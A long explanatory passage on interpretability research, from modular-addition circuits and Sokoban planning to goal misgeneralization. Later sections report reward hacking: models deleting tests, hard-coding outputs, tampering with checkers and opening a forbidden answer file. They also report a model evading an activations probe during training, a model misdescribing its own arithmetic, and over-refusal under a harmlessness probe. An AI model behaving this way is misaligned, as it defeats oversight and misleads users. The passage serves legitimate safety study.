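The method is easier to follow modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 2. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a circle, or 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are -0.223 and -0.901, and their sines are -0.975 and -0.434. The first identity gives 0.200 - 0.423 = -0.223 for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives 0.975 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle for 2. Only three frequencies give different cosines modulo 7, and the next table adds them up.

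| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.223 | -0.901 | 0.623 | -0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | -0.223 | -0.901 | -0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.623 | -0.223 | -0.901 | -0.5 |
| 4 | -0.223 | -0.901 | 0.623 | -0.5 |
| 5 | -0.901 | 0.623 | -0.223 | -0.5 |
| 6 | -0.901 | 0.623 | -0.223 | -0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone would score 2 only slightly higher than its neighbours, 1 and 3. The other frequencies lower the neighbours' scores, and all three waves peak together only at 2. These other frequencies matter more modulo 113, where frequency 1 alone would give the neighbours of the right answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The trained network mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours would each score -1.97.

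### How the researchers checked the method

Nanda and colleagues found repeating patterns in the weights that represent the input numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in these patterns, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those six. The researchers then looked at the weights between the neurons and the logits. If the method was right, these weights should extract ten quantities from the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Ten cosine and sine patterns reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55%. The extracted quantities also closely matched the cosines and sines of a + b, which explained between 93% and 98% of their variation.

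A close match could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also changed the network and measured the effect on its loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that match cosines and sines of a + b | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
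| Keep only the ten quantities that the output weights pick out | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten quantities | 5.27 |

Removing the ten quantities raised the network's loss above 4.73, the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing everything else lowered the loss. The trigonometric formulas therefore describe the activity that produces the network's correct answers, and the rest is mostly noise that makes its answers slightly worse. This is some of the strongest evidence for any account of a trained network, but getting it took a lot of manual work on a network that does one small task. The formulas also fit 79 of the neurons less well than the others.

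### Sudden generalisation with gradual causes

The network got all its training pairs right early on, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low. At around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in small transformers in 2022. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some people suspected that transformers caused it until others found it in different kinds of network.

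Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they checked saved copies of the weights to see when the network had begun to use them. They measured how well the network did with those frequencies removed from the logits, and then with everything else removed. They found that training had three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Change inside the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | It learns the training pairs without the five frequencies | High |
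| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | It relies more and more on the five frequencies | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights that hold memorised answers shrink | Drops suddenly |

The likely cause is weight decay, which in this experiment shrank every weight by about 0.1% per step. Once the network has memorised its training pairs, the loss is close to zero and has little effect on the weights. Weight decay continues to shrink them, which favours any solution that gives the same answers with smaller weights. The network did not grok when trained without weight decay or something similar.

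Barez and colleagues describe a later theory in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra training pair, whereas the rotation method needs the same amount for any number of pairs. The theory predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

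For about 8,000 epochs, testing the network on unseen pairs would have shown almost no progress, although the general method was forming the whole time. The internal measurements do show the progress, but they depend on five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found only by studying the finished network. They had no way to predict when accuracy on unseen pairs would jump.

### Addition in a language model

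A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. A program that adds two-digit numbers the way schools teach it might look like this:

```
def add_two_digit(a, b):
    ones = a % 10 + b % 10
    carry = ones // 10
    tens = a // 10 + b // 10 + carry
    return 10 * tens + ones % 10
```

For 36 + 59, the ones add up to 15, so the carry is 1. The tens and the carry add up to 9, so the function returns 95.

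In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a replacement model, in which units called features, which are easier to interpret, stand in for the original neurons. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes this method. The researchers worked out what each feature responds to by recording its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

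Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths that run side by side when the model adds two numbers. One estimates the size of the answer. In this path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. There, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. They compare features like the first one in each path to entries in a lookup table. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

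The two paths then combine to give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, because anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. There is also no separate step for carrying, because the rough path estimates the sum from the full numbers, and that estimate already includes the ten that a person would carry.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same two paths as before, not the school method the model had described. Lindsey and colleagues say this mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately.

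The last-digit feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum. In a list of scientific references, it was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18, which ends in 8. In a table of astronomical measurements, the same 6 and 9 feature helped the model predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. A programmer would also reuse an addition function, but would have to write the code that calls it. Researchers do not yet know how the model detects that a reference or a table calls for addition.

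These results are less certain than those for the modular network. The replacement model only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. The change from 1995 to 1998 is good evidence that the last-digit feature matters, but no one has tested the full account of 36 + 59 as thoroughly as the rotation method.

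### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a similar mixture of partial rules in the neurons of four open models. Their main example was Llama3-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights. They gave it short problems such as "226 - 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, to see which components affected the answer. A few attention components copied the numbers and the operator to the final position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer.

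Each of the four operations needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%. Each neuron tended to respond to a simple pattern. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded when the first number was even, or when dividing the result by a certain number left a particular remainder. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because each rule is too weak to give the answer alone and no overall procedure puts the rules in order.

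Suppose a model is computing 226 - 68. One group of neurons favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Of the 31 numbers the first group favours, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of those only 158, the correct answer, is also favoured by the third group. The model combines the three groups by adding their contributions to the logits and choosing the number with the highest total, rather than by eliminating candidates one after another.

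An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. To test whether the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

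The model still makes mistakes. On the problems it failed, the neurons' total push towards the right answer was a little weaker than on the ones it got right. Too few applicable rules can't explain the failures, because on average slightly more neurons were associated with the failed problems. Some neurons don't activate on problems that fit their pattern, and others push only weakly towards the correct number. The hand-written function has no rules that apply only most of the time.

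The rules also seem to have built up gradually. Nikankin and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published copies of its weights from throughout training, and found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. Their analysis could start only at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first copy that was good at arithmetic, so an earlier method could have appeared and disappeared before then.

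Whether this is an algorithm depends partly on how we define one. The modular network also adds up several clues that are too weak on their own, but its clues follow a single formula, which guarantees that the right answer gets the highest score. Nobody has found such a formula for Llama's rules, though they might be pieces of a more regular method that the researchers' categories don't capture. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognise, and that a model reading numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

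### Plans in a network trained by reward

All of these networks learned from supplied answers. Sokoban is a good test of what a network can learn from reward alone. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. To solve it, a programmer would probably write a search algorithm.

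```
while positions_to_try:
    position = positions_to_try.pop(0)
    if all_boxes_on_targets(position):
        return position.moves
    positions_to_try += positions_after_legal_moves(position)
```

The program keeps a list of positions and tries every legal move from each one until it finds a solution. (A real solver would also skip positions it has already seen.) The function that works out the legal moves contains the rules of the game.

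In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), that plays Sokoban well without such a function. It is model-free, meaning it has no built-in part that predicts what a move will do. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, each a grid with one activation per square of the board. The three layers run three times before every move, and their activations carry over to the next move. The network solves more levels when made to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

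In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans inside such a network. They had trained it over 250 million moves on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. For each square, they asked in which direction a box would next leave it and from which direction the player would next step onto it. The possible answers to each question were up, down, left, right and never.

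They then trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these answers from the network's activations. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, and it had 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board itself. A classifier this small could hardly solve a level, so the information about future moves must already have been in the activations.

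The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive runs of the layers. In some levels, a direct route appeared first, then a longer one replaced it because the direct route was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions kept getting more accurate.

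Activations can predict a move without causing it, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. To change its choice, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the desired direction to the activations at the start of the long route. For comparison, they did the same with probes that had random weights. The table gives the share of 200 levels of each type that the network then solved by the long route.

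| Route edited | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits to the player's route worked nearly every time, but those to the box's route were less reliable, especially in layer 1, where random changes succeeded more than half as often as the intended ones. Results also varied greatly between random probes. Even so, the gap between intended and random changes is large enough to show that the network acts on these activations.

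### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC network with the same layout and found that many of its channels could be read directly, without probes. In a channel for "push right", for example, a high activation at a square means a box there will go right. Of the 96 channels, 59 held planned paths for boxes, the player or both. Another 16 held the next move or the positions of objects, and the researchers couldn't label the other 21.

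The researchers tested these labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the difference doesn't come just from the number of channels. They also changed the activations in the path channels for boxes to make the network choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe. Changing the channels for the player's own path worked only 53.2% of the time, because those channels affect the next move only when the player isn't pushing a box.

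The network extends its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 6. The box must then move right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first weights to process the board activate the "push right" channel at the box, in column 2, and next to the target, in column 5. One kernel extends the plan forwards from column 2 to column 3, and another extends it backwards from column 5 to column 4, which completes the route. Other kernels let a plan turn a corner by passing activation from one channel to another, such as from "push down" to "push right". These kernels have smaller weights, so routes tend to go straight where they can.

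A wall puts a negative value into the path channels. The kernels that extend a route also carry this value back along it, erasing the last few steps and leaving room for another route. If two routes would push a box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other at that square until only the stronger one is left. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect two such channels, both routes stayed active.

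Together these parts do much of what the search program does. They keep possible routes, extend them according to the rules of the game and drop the ones that fail. But the network has no list of positions and no separate function for legal moves. The weights that extend a route also encode how boxes move, and the activation that marks a route also represents how promising it is.

The network's preference for short routes shows how different a learned method can be from the reward that produced it. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1 points, so a programmer might have written a variable for the length of each route. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of one in the path channels. The network usually picks short routes because they connect a box to its target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. When the researchers used this knowledge to give a longer route an advantage,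 the network took that route.

Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Their evidence for evaluation was the weakest of the three, because it came mainly from examples of routes that changed. The spread of negative values back from walls adds to that evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The evidence that it searches is good. Their suggestion that the path activations also act as a value function is less exact, because the activations resemble one only in some ways.

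Much of the network is still unexplained. The researchers have not labelled 21 of its channels, and they can only suggest how it estimates its future reward, probably by counting active squares. The network is also unusually easy to inspect because each activation belongs to a square of the board, and language models have no such layout to guide researchers. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in another grid game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less tidy setting.

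### What trained weights lack

The person who wrote `add_two_digit` chose what each line would do. But nobody decided that Claude 3.5 Haiku should estimate the size of a sum, or that a neuron in Llama should respond to results between 150 and 180. According to Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a model's developers cannot at first understand the strategies it learns.

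The weights also come without names or comments. In a handwritten program, a reader can often guess what something does from a name like `carry`, though names can mislead. A researcher can't learn what "neuron 12,439 in layer 24" does until someone plots its activity on thousands of subtractions. Machine code has no comments either, but it comes from a program that somebody wrote, so it usually has an intended purpose that a researcher can try to recover. With a trained network, the researcher has to propose a purpose and then test it.

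Parallel routes to the same answer make those tests harder to interpret. If a programmer deletes the carry from `add_two_digit`, the function gets 36 + 59 wrong but still gets 12 + 34 right, which shows what the carry was for. In Llama, switching off all the neurons for one rule left about two-thirds of the affected answers correct, because other rules still supported the right number. A small effect could therefore mean that a component does little, or that other components compensate for its loss.

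Training also doesn't require exact intermediate steps. The right answer only needs the highest logit by a comfortable margin, so an intermediate estimate of 92 is good enough for a sum of 95. Approximate steps don't always make the final answers worse. The modular network is almost always right even though its neurons only approximate the trigonometric formulas.

The training data also affect which problems a learned method can solve. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its long plans tended to fade on larger ones. After the researchers made the plan-extending kernels 1.4 times stronger, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. A hand-written search would have worked on the larger board without changes. Yet learned methods can also succeed on problems unlike those in training. Bush and colleagues' network still formed plans on boards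 with extra boxes and targets, and on boards where walls appeared or disappeared during play.

### Readable weights in the same architecture

The architecture of a transformer doesn't by itself make the weights unreadable. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns short written programs into the weights of a working transformer, with no training. The programs use RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. This one computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

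```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the text "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler turns the first line into a block of neurons and the other two into an attention component. It also reserves a separate place in the residual stream for every variable, so anyone with the compiler's labels can follow the calculation. The compiled network keeps 14 numbers per token, of which 12 describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the fraction.

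Lindner and colleagues then used gradient descent to compress their compiled networks into fewer numbers per token. They froze the original weights and trained only one matrix, which mapped the residual stream into a smaller space. The counting network worked about as well with six numbers as with 14. With eight, it mostly kept the information it needed in separate places, dropped what it didn't need and stored other items in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

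They also compressed a network that sorts numbers. The compiled version marks each number's sorted position by switching on one of several slots. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but it stored that position as a single number on a scale. The encoding changed even though the researchers had trained the compressed version to match the original network's activations at every layer as well as its answers. As a result, the compiler's labels no longer exactly described what the network was doing.

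Transformers can therefore have readable weights, and a little training can make those weights harder to read without noticeably worsening the answers. These experiments can't show how much of the difficulty of reading a large language model comes from training and how much comes from its size or the complexity of language. Compiled networks are tiny and inefficient, and Lindner and colleagues think nobody is likely to ever compile a full language model. Because a method that can't recover a known program is unlikely to recover an unknown one, they recommend using compiled networks as a minimum test of methods for reading trained networks.

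## Why the same reward can produce different computations

Training scores a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training case get the same loss or reward, however different their internal computations are. The score doesn't favor either computation. Researchers call this underdetermination, or underspecification. Fel, Kowal and colleagues point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) that two features that lower the loss equally well are equally good choices as far as training is concerned.

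### Different weights, same answers

The simplest differences between networks, such as the order of their neurons, don't change the computation. If neurons A and B in the small network swap places and take their weights with them, every output stays the same. There are n! ways to order n neurons, and for the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, that number has 1,167 digits. A neuron's number therefore identifies it only within the training run that produced it.

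Rescaling a neuron also doesn't change the outputs. If we double A's incoming weights to 1.0 and 0.5 and halve its output weight to 0.3, its activation on inputs 1 and 2 rises from 1.0 to 2.0, but its contribution to the output is still 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. This works for every input, because doubling the sum also doubles the activation after the cut-off.

The original and rescaled networks have the same loss but get different updates. After one step towards "yes" with a learning rate of 0.1, the original network's probability of "yes" rises from 0.599 to 0.636, while the rescaled network's rises to 0.651. Networks that behave identically at one point in training can therefore behave differently later.

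More serious differences appear when two inputs always vary together. Suppose the second input is twice the first in every training case. A network could then rely on both inputs, only the first, or only the second, and its outputs in training would not show which.

| A's weights on the two inputs | P(yes) for 1 and 2 | P(yes) for 2 and 4 | P(yes) for 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.599 | 0.690 | 0.679 |
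| 1.0 and 0 | 0.599 | 0.690 | 0.769 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.690 | 0.574 |

The last column is a case that never occurs in training. More training won't remove the differences between the rows. In plain gradient descent, each update moves a weight in proportion to its input, so A's second weight always moves twice as far as its first. This keeps twice the first weight minus the second constant at the value set by the starting weights, which is 0.75, 2 and -0.5 in the three rows.

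### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can also use different methods yet give the same answer to every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. Some learned the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others learned a previously undescribed method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza.

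Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The Clock adds the two angles. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. With θ for a number's angle, the two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

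$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance from the centre to the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary 12-hour clock face, 3 + 4 and 1 + 6 both make 7. The Clock gives 7 a score of 1 for both sums, whereas the Pizza gives it 0.97 for 3 + 4 and only 0.26 for 1 + 6. The Pizza fails completely for numbers on opposite sides of the face, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

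A network can make up for this by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut one Pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with all six it made no mistakes.

The dependence on distance revealed which method the network used. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in each isolated circle's logits in that network, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Both kinds of network answered correctly, so their answers could not have shown the difference.

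The architecture largely determined which method a network learned. The Clock has to multiply values from the two numbers, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values. Two neurons that cut off negative inputs can compute an absolute value together, because one passes on positive sums and the other passes on negative sums with their sign reversed. The researchers varied the strength of attention, from ordinary attention down to attention that treated every token alike. Networks with strong attention learned the Clock and those with weak attention learned the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock.

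Networks can also learn methods other than these two. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the researchers' strict test for arranging the numbers in clean circles. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left those networks to be analyzed in later work.

### The coin at the end of the level

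The best-known demonstration that reward can leave behaviour undetermined used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The character started at the left, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points.

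The network learned to finish the levels. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the character generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

The share of coins collected can make the result look milder than it was. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the network on 50,000 new levels. The network got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, because it often bumped into the coin on the way. In one level, the trained network kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues' own comparison suggests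 the coin had a little influence, since their network missed it somewhat less often than a policy for which the coin was invisible.

In every training level, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same moves and earned the same reward, so no record of the training could have revealed the problem. The reward was specified correctly, but the training levels included no case in which the two rules led to different moves, just as the small network never saw inputs 2 and 1.

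The network might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the wall. The character reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. The network also had a critic, which estimated future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Neither the critic nor the actor, which chose the moves, tracked the coin, and the two had learned different things even though they shared most of their layers and trained on the same games.

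Adding training cases where the rules lead to different actions helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network went to it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to learn to find coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues partly solved the problem without new rewards. Their proprietary method proposed two possible reward rules, a person picked the right one from a pair of images, and after further training the network got the coin in 71.70% of levels. All of these remedies require someone to suspect the ambiguity, or at least to collect situations that expose it.

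### When the unintended method scores better

The CoinRun network lost reward once the coin moved. In reward hacking, by contrast, a model earns high reward without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training encourages this because the reward describes only part of the objective, and training reinforces any behaviour that earns it, whether or not that behaviour solves the task. Programming is a common setting for reward hacking. A model gets software with a known bug, and its reward depends on whether hidden tests pass. The model can fix the bug, but it can also alter the tests, write code that handles only the tested inputs, or make the program exit early and report success.

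In GRPO, for example, suppose two of eight attempts pass, one by repairing the code and the other by deleting a test. Both get an advantage of +1.73. Which method wins in the long run depends on how often each one works. If a model uses the hack with probability q, and the hack and the honest method succeed with probabilities s_hack and s_honest, the average push on the logit for hacking is

$$q(1-q)(s_{\text{hack}} - s_{\text{honest}})$$

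When the two success rates are equal, the push is zero and reward favors neither approach. If the hack always works and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, the push is 0.089 at q = 0.15 and stays positive until the model always hacks. By then it no longer makes honest attempts, so reward can't improve them.

Such hacks also occur without anyone planting them. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training models on several kinds of task, reports that models copied the official bug fix from the software's version history or recovered a missing function from a spare copy elsewhere on the machine. The developers then deleted the histories and spare copies and protected the test files, which blocks only the loopholes they had found.

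Hacking learned on one task can also show up on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models number puzzles in which they could tamper with the program that checked the answers. In one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate of hacking rose from 4% to 41% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On separate programming problems, 5% to 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits that hard-coded the expected outputs, a different trick from overriding the checker. The change therefore seems broader than one memorised trick, although the fine-tuning makes it harder to say how much of it reward caused.

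First training a model to have good character does not seem to prevent this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) put character-trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through reinforcement learning in deliberately hackable programming environments. Afterwards, the models hacked on unfamiliar tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so only a hack or a special case could pass the tests.

### Adding signals from inside the model to the reward

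If scores on outputs can't distinguish two methods, a trainer could also score something inside the network. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried this in work the company announced on November 5, 2026. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. The target itself was in a separate file, which they instructed the model not to open. A correct answer earned 1 point on the first attempt and slightly less on later ones.

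The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations at layer 19 to tell forbidden file accesses from permitted ones. During reinforcement learning, the model made 32 attempts at each puzzle. For each attempt, the program took the probe's highest reading, calculated how many standard deviations it was above or below the average for the 32 attempts, and subtracted up to 0.4 times that number from the reward, so an attempt that looked more like cheating than the others received a lower reward. After training, the researchers also tested the models on chess puzzles that came with a forbidden solution file.

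| Training on Countdown | Opened file, Countdown | Solved honestly, Countdown | Opened file, chess | Solved honestly, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from probe on the model itself | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from probe on a separate frozen model | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

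With the ordinary reward, the model learned within ten updates to open the file every time. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations made no difference, so the effect depended on what the probe detected. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one run out of three.

"Honestly" here means only that the model did not open the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, and the researchers left this pattern in place as the other way to earn full reward. The high honest score on Countdown may therefore depend on a pattern as accidental as the position of the coin. The chess results are better evidence that the penalty changed something more general.

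Signals from inside a network can also resolve an ambiguity that the training data leave open. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier on 2,066 pictures in which every water bird appeared in front of water and every land bird in front of land. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. They then penalized the classifier when its answer depended on the direction in its activations that represented the background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. They found this direction using pictures of 64 birds on both backgrounds. They didn't need to label the birds, but they had to know that the background was the problem.

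In models with 7 to 32 billion weights, a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user objects to a correct answer. These models are about 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Booth quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University who had commented on a draft of the paper, as saying that "this could be a breakthrough". She added that the method's usefulness depends partly on whether the gains justify the human effort needed to find and interpret the patterns.

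### When training breaks the probe

The main objection is that a model can learn to exploit a probe, as it can any other score. One commenter on the post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guessed that a model would quickly learn to keep its thinking from triggering the probe. The commenter expected that, with reinforcement learning, the evasion would also work against other probes. The behaviour would then continue, and the researchers would have lost their means of seeing it.

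There are two ways for training to lower a probe's reading. With c for the reading on an answer and π for the answer's probability, the gradient of the average reading is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[c] = \mathbb{E}[\,c\,\nabla \ln \pi\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,\nabla c\,]$$

Gradient descent with E[c∇ln π] makes answers with high readings less likely, which is the aim, while gradient descent with E[∇c] changes the activations so that the same answer gets a lower reading. A program can leave out E[∇c] by treating the reading as a fixed number, as it treats any other reward.

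In the Countdown experiment, the original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden file accesses fell from 98% to 57% when the program included E[∇c], where 50% is chance. When the program left it out, accuracy was still between 87% and 90%. A newly trained probe reached 97% to 98% on every version of the model, so a simple classifier could still read the information. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's earlier project on hallucinations, also reported that its probe still worked as a monitor after training. The company ran that probe on a frozen copy of the model because, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, it hoped that learning not to hallucinate would be easier than learning to evade detection.

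Retraining the probe during training can make things worse, even though it seems like an obvious defence. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes it as more worrying than using a fixed probe. Fel and colleagues tested a version of this in a tiny network by repeatedly finding and deleting the direction that carried an unwanted feature. When they deleted it every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature along a new direction that a simple probe could read. When they deleted it at least every 10 steps, simple probes found almost no trace of the feature, but the network's accuracy showed that it was still using it. The network had combined the feature with others in a form that only a more complex probe could read.

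The researchers reply that these escapes happen but are predictable. Training moves information around a constraint because the task still rewards using that information, and a suitable probe can detect each kind of escape they found. They conclude that the risk calls for careful measurement, not for avoiding such training altogether, and they leave open whether their results will hold for the largest models.

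The evidence for this reply is encouraging but narrow. The researchers tested the probes by feeding the trained models recordings of the untrained model's attempts. This shows that a trained model still represents a forbidden file access when it reads about one, but not that a probe would catch a new kind of cheating that the trained model came up with. Someone also has to know what to look for before training a new probe.

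Even a probe that keeps working can be a poor training target. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues rewarded two models only for answers that a frozen model's activations marked as harmless. Harmfulness scores fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, and with longer training their answers turned into repeated refusals or long moralising passages. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a simple probe detected almost perfectly whether a small model's arithmetic was correct, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

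### What narrows the choice

Training favors some of the computations that score equally well over others. In the small network with matched inputs, the starting weights determine how much A relies on each input. Weight decay reduces their influence by shrinking the part of the weights that the data leave undetermined. The smallest weights that still give A an activation of 1.0 when the inputs are 1 and 2 are 0.2 and 0.4, so A would come to depend mostly on the second input. The second input is no more relevant than the first, but it is larger, so a given weight on it has more effect.

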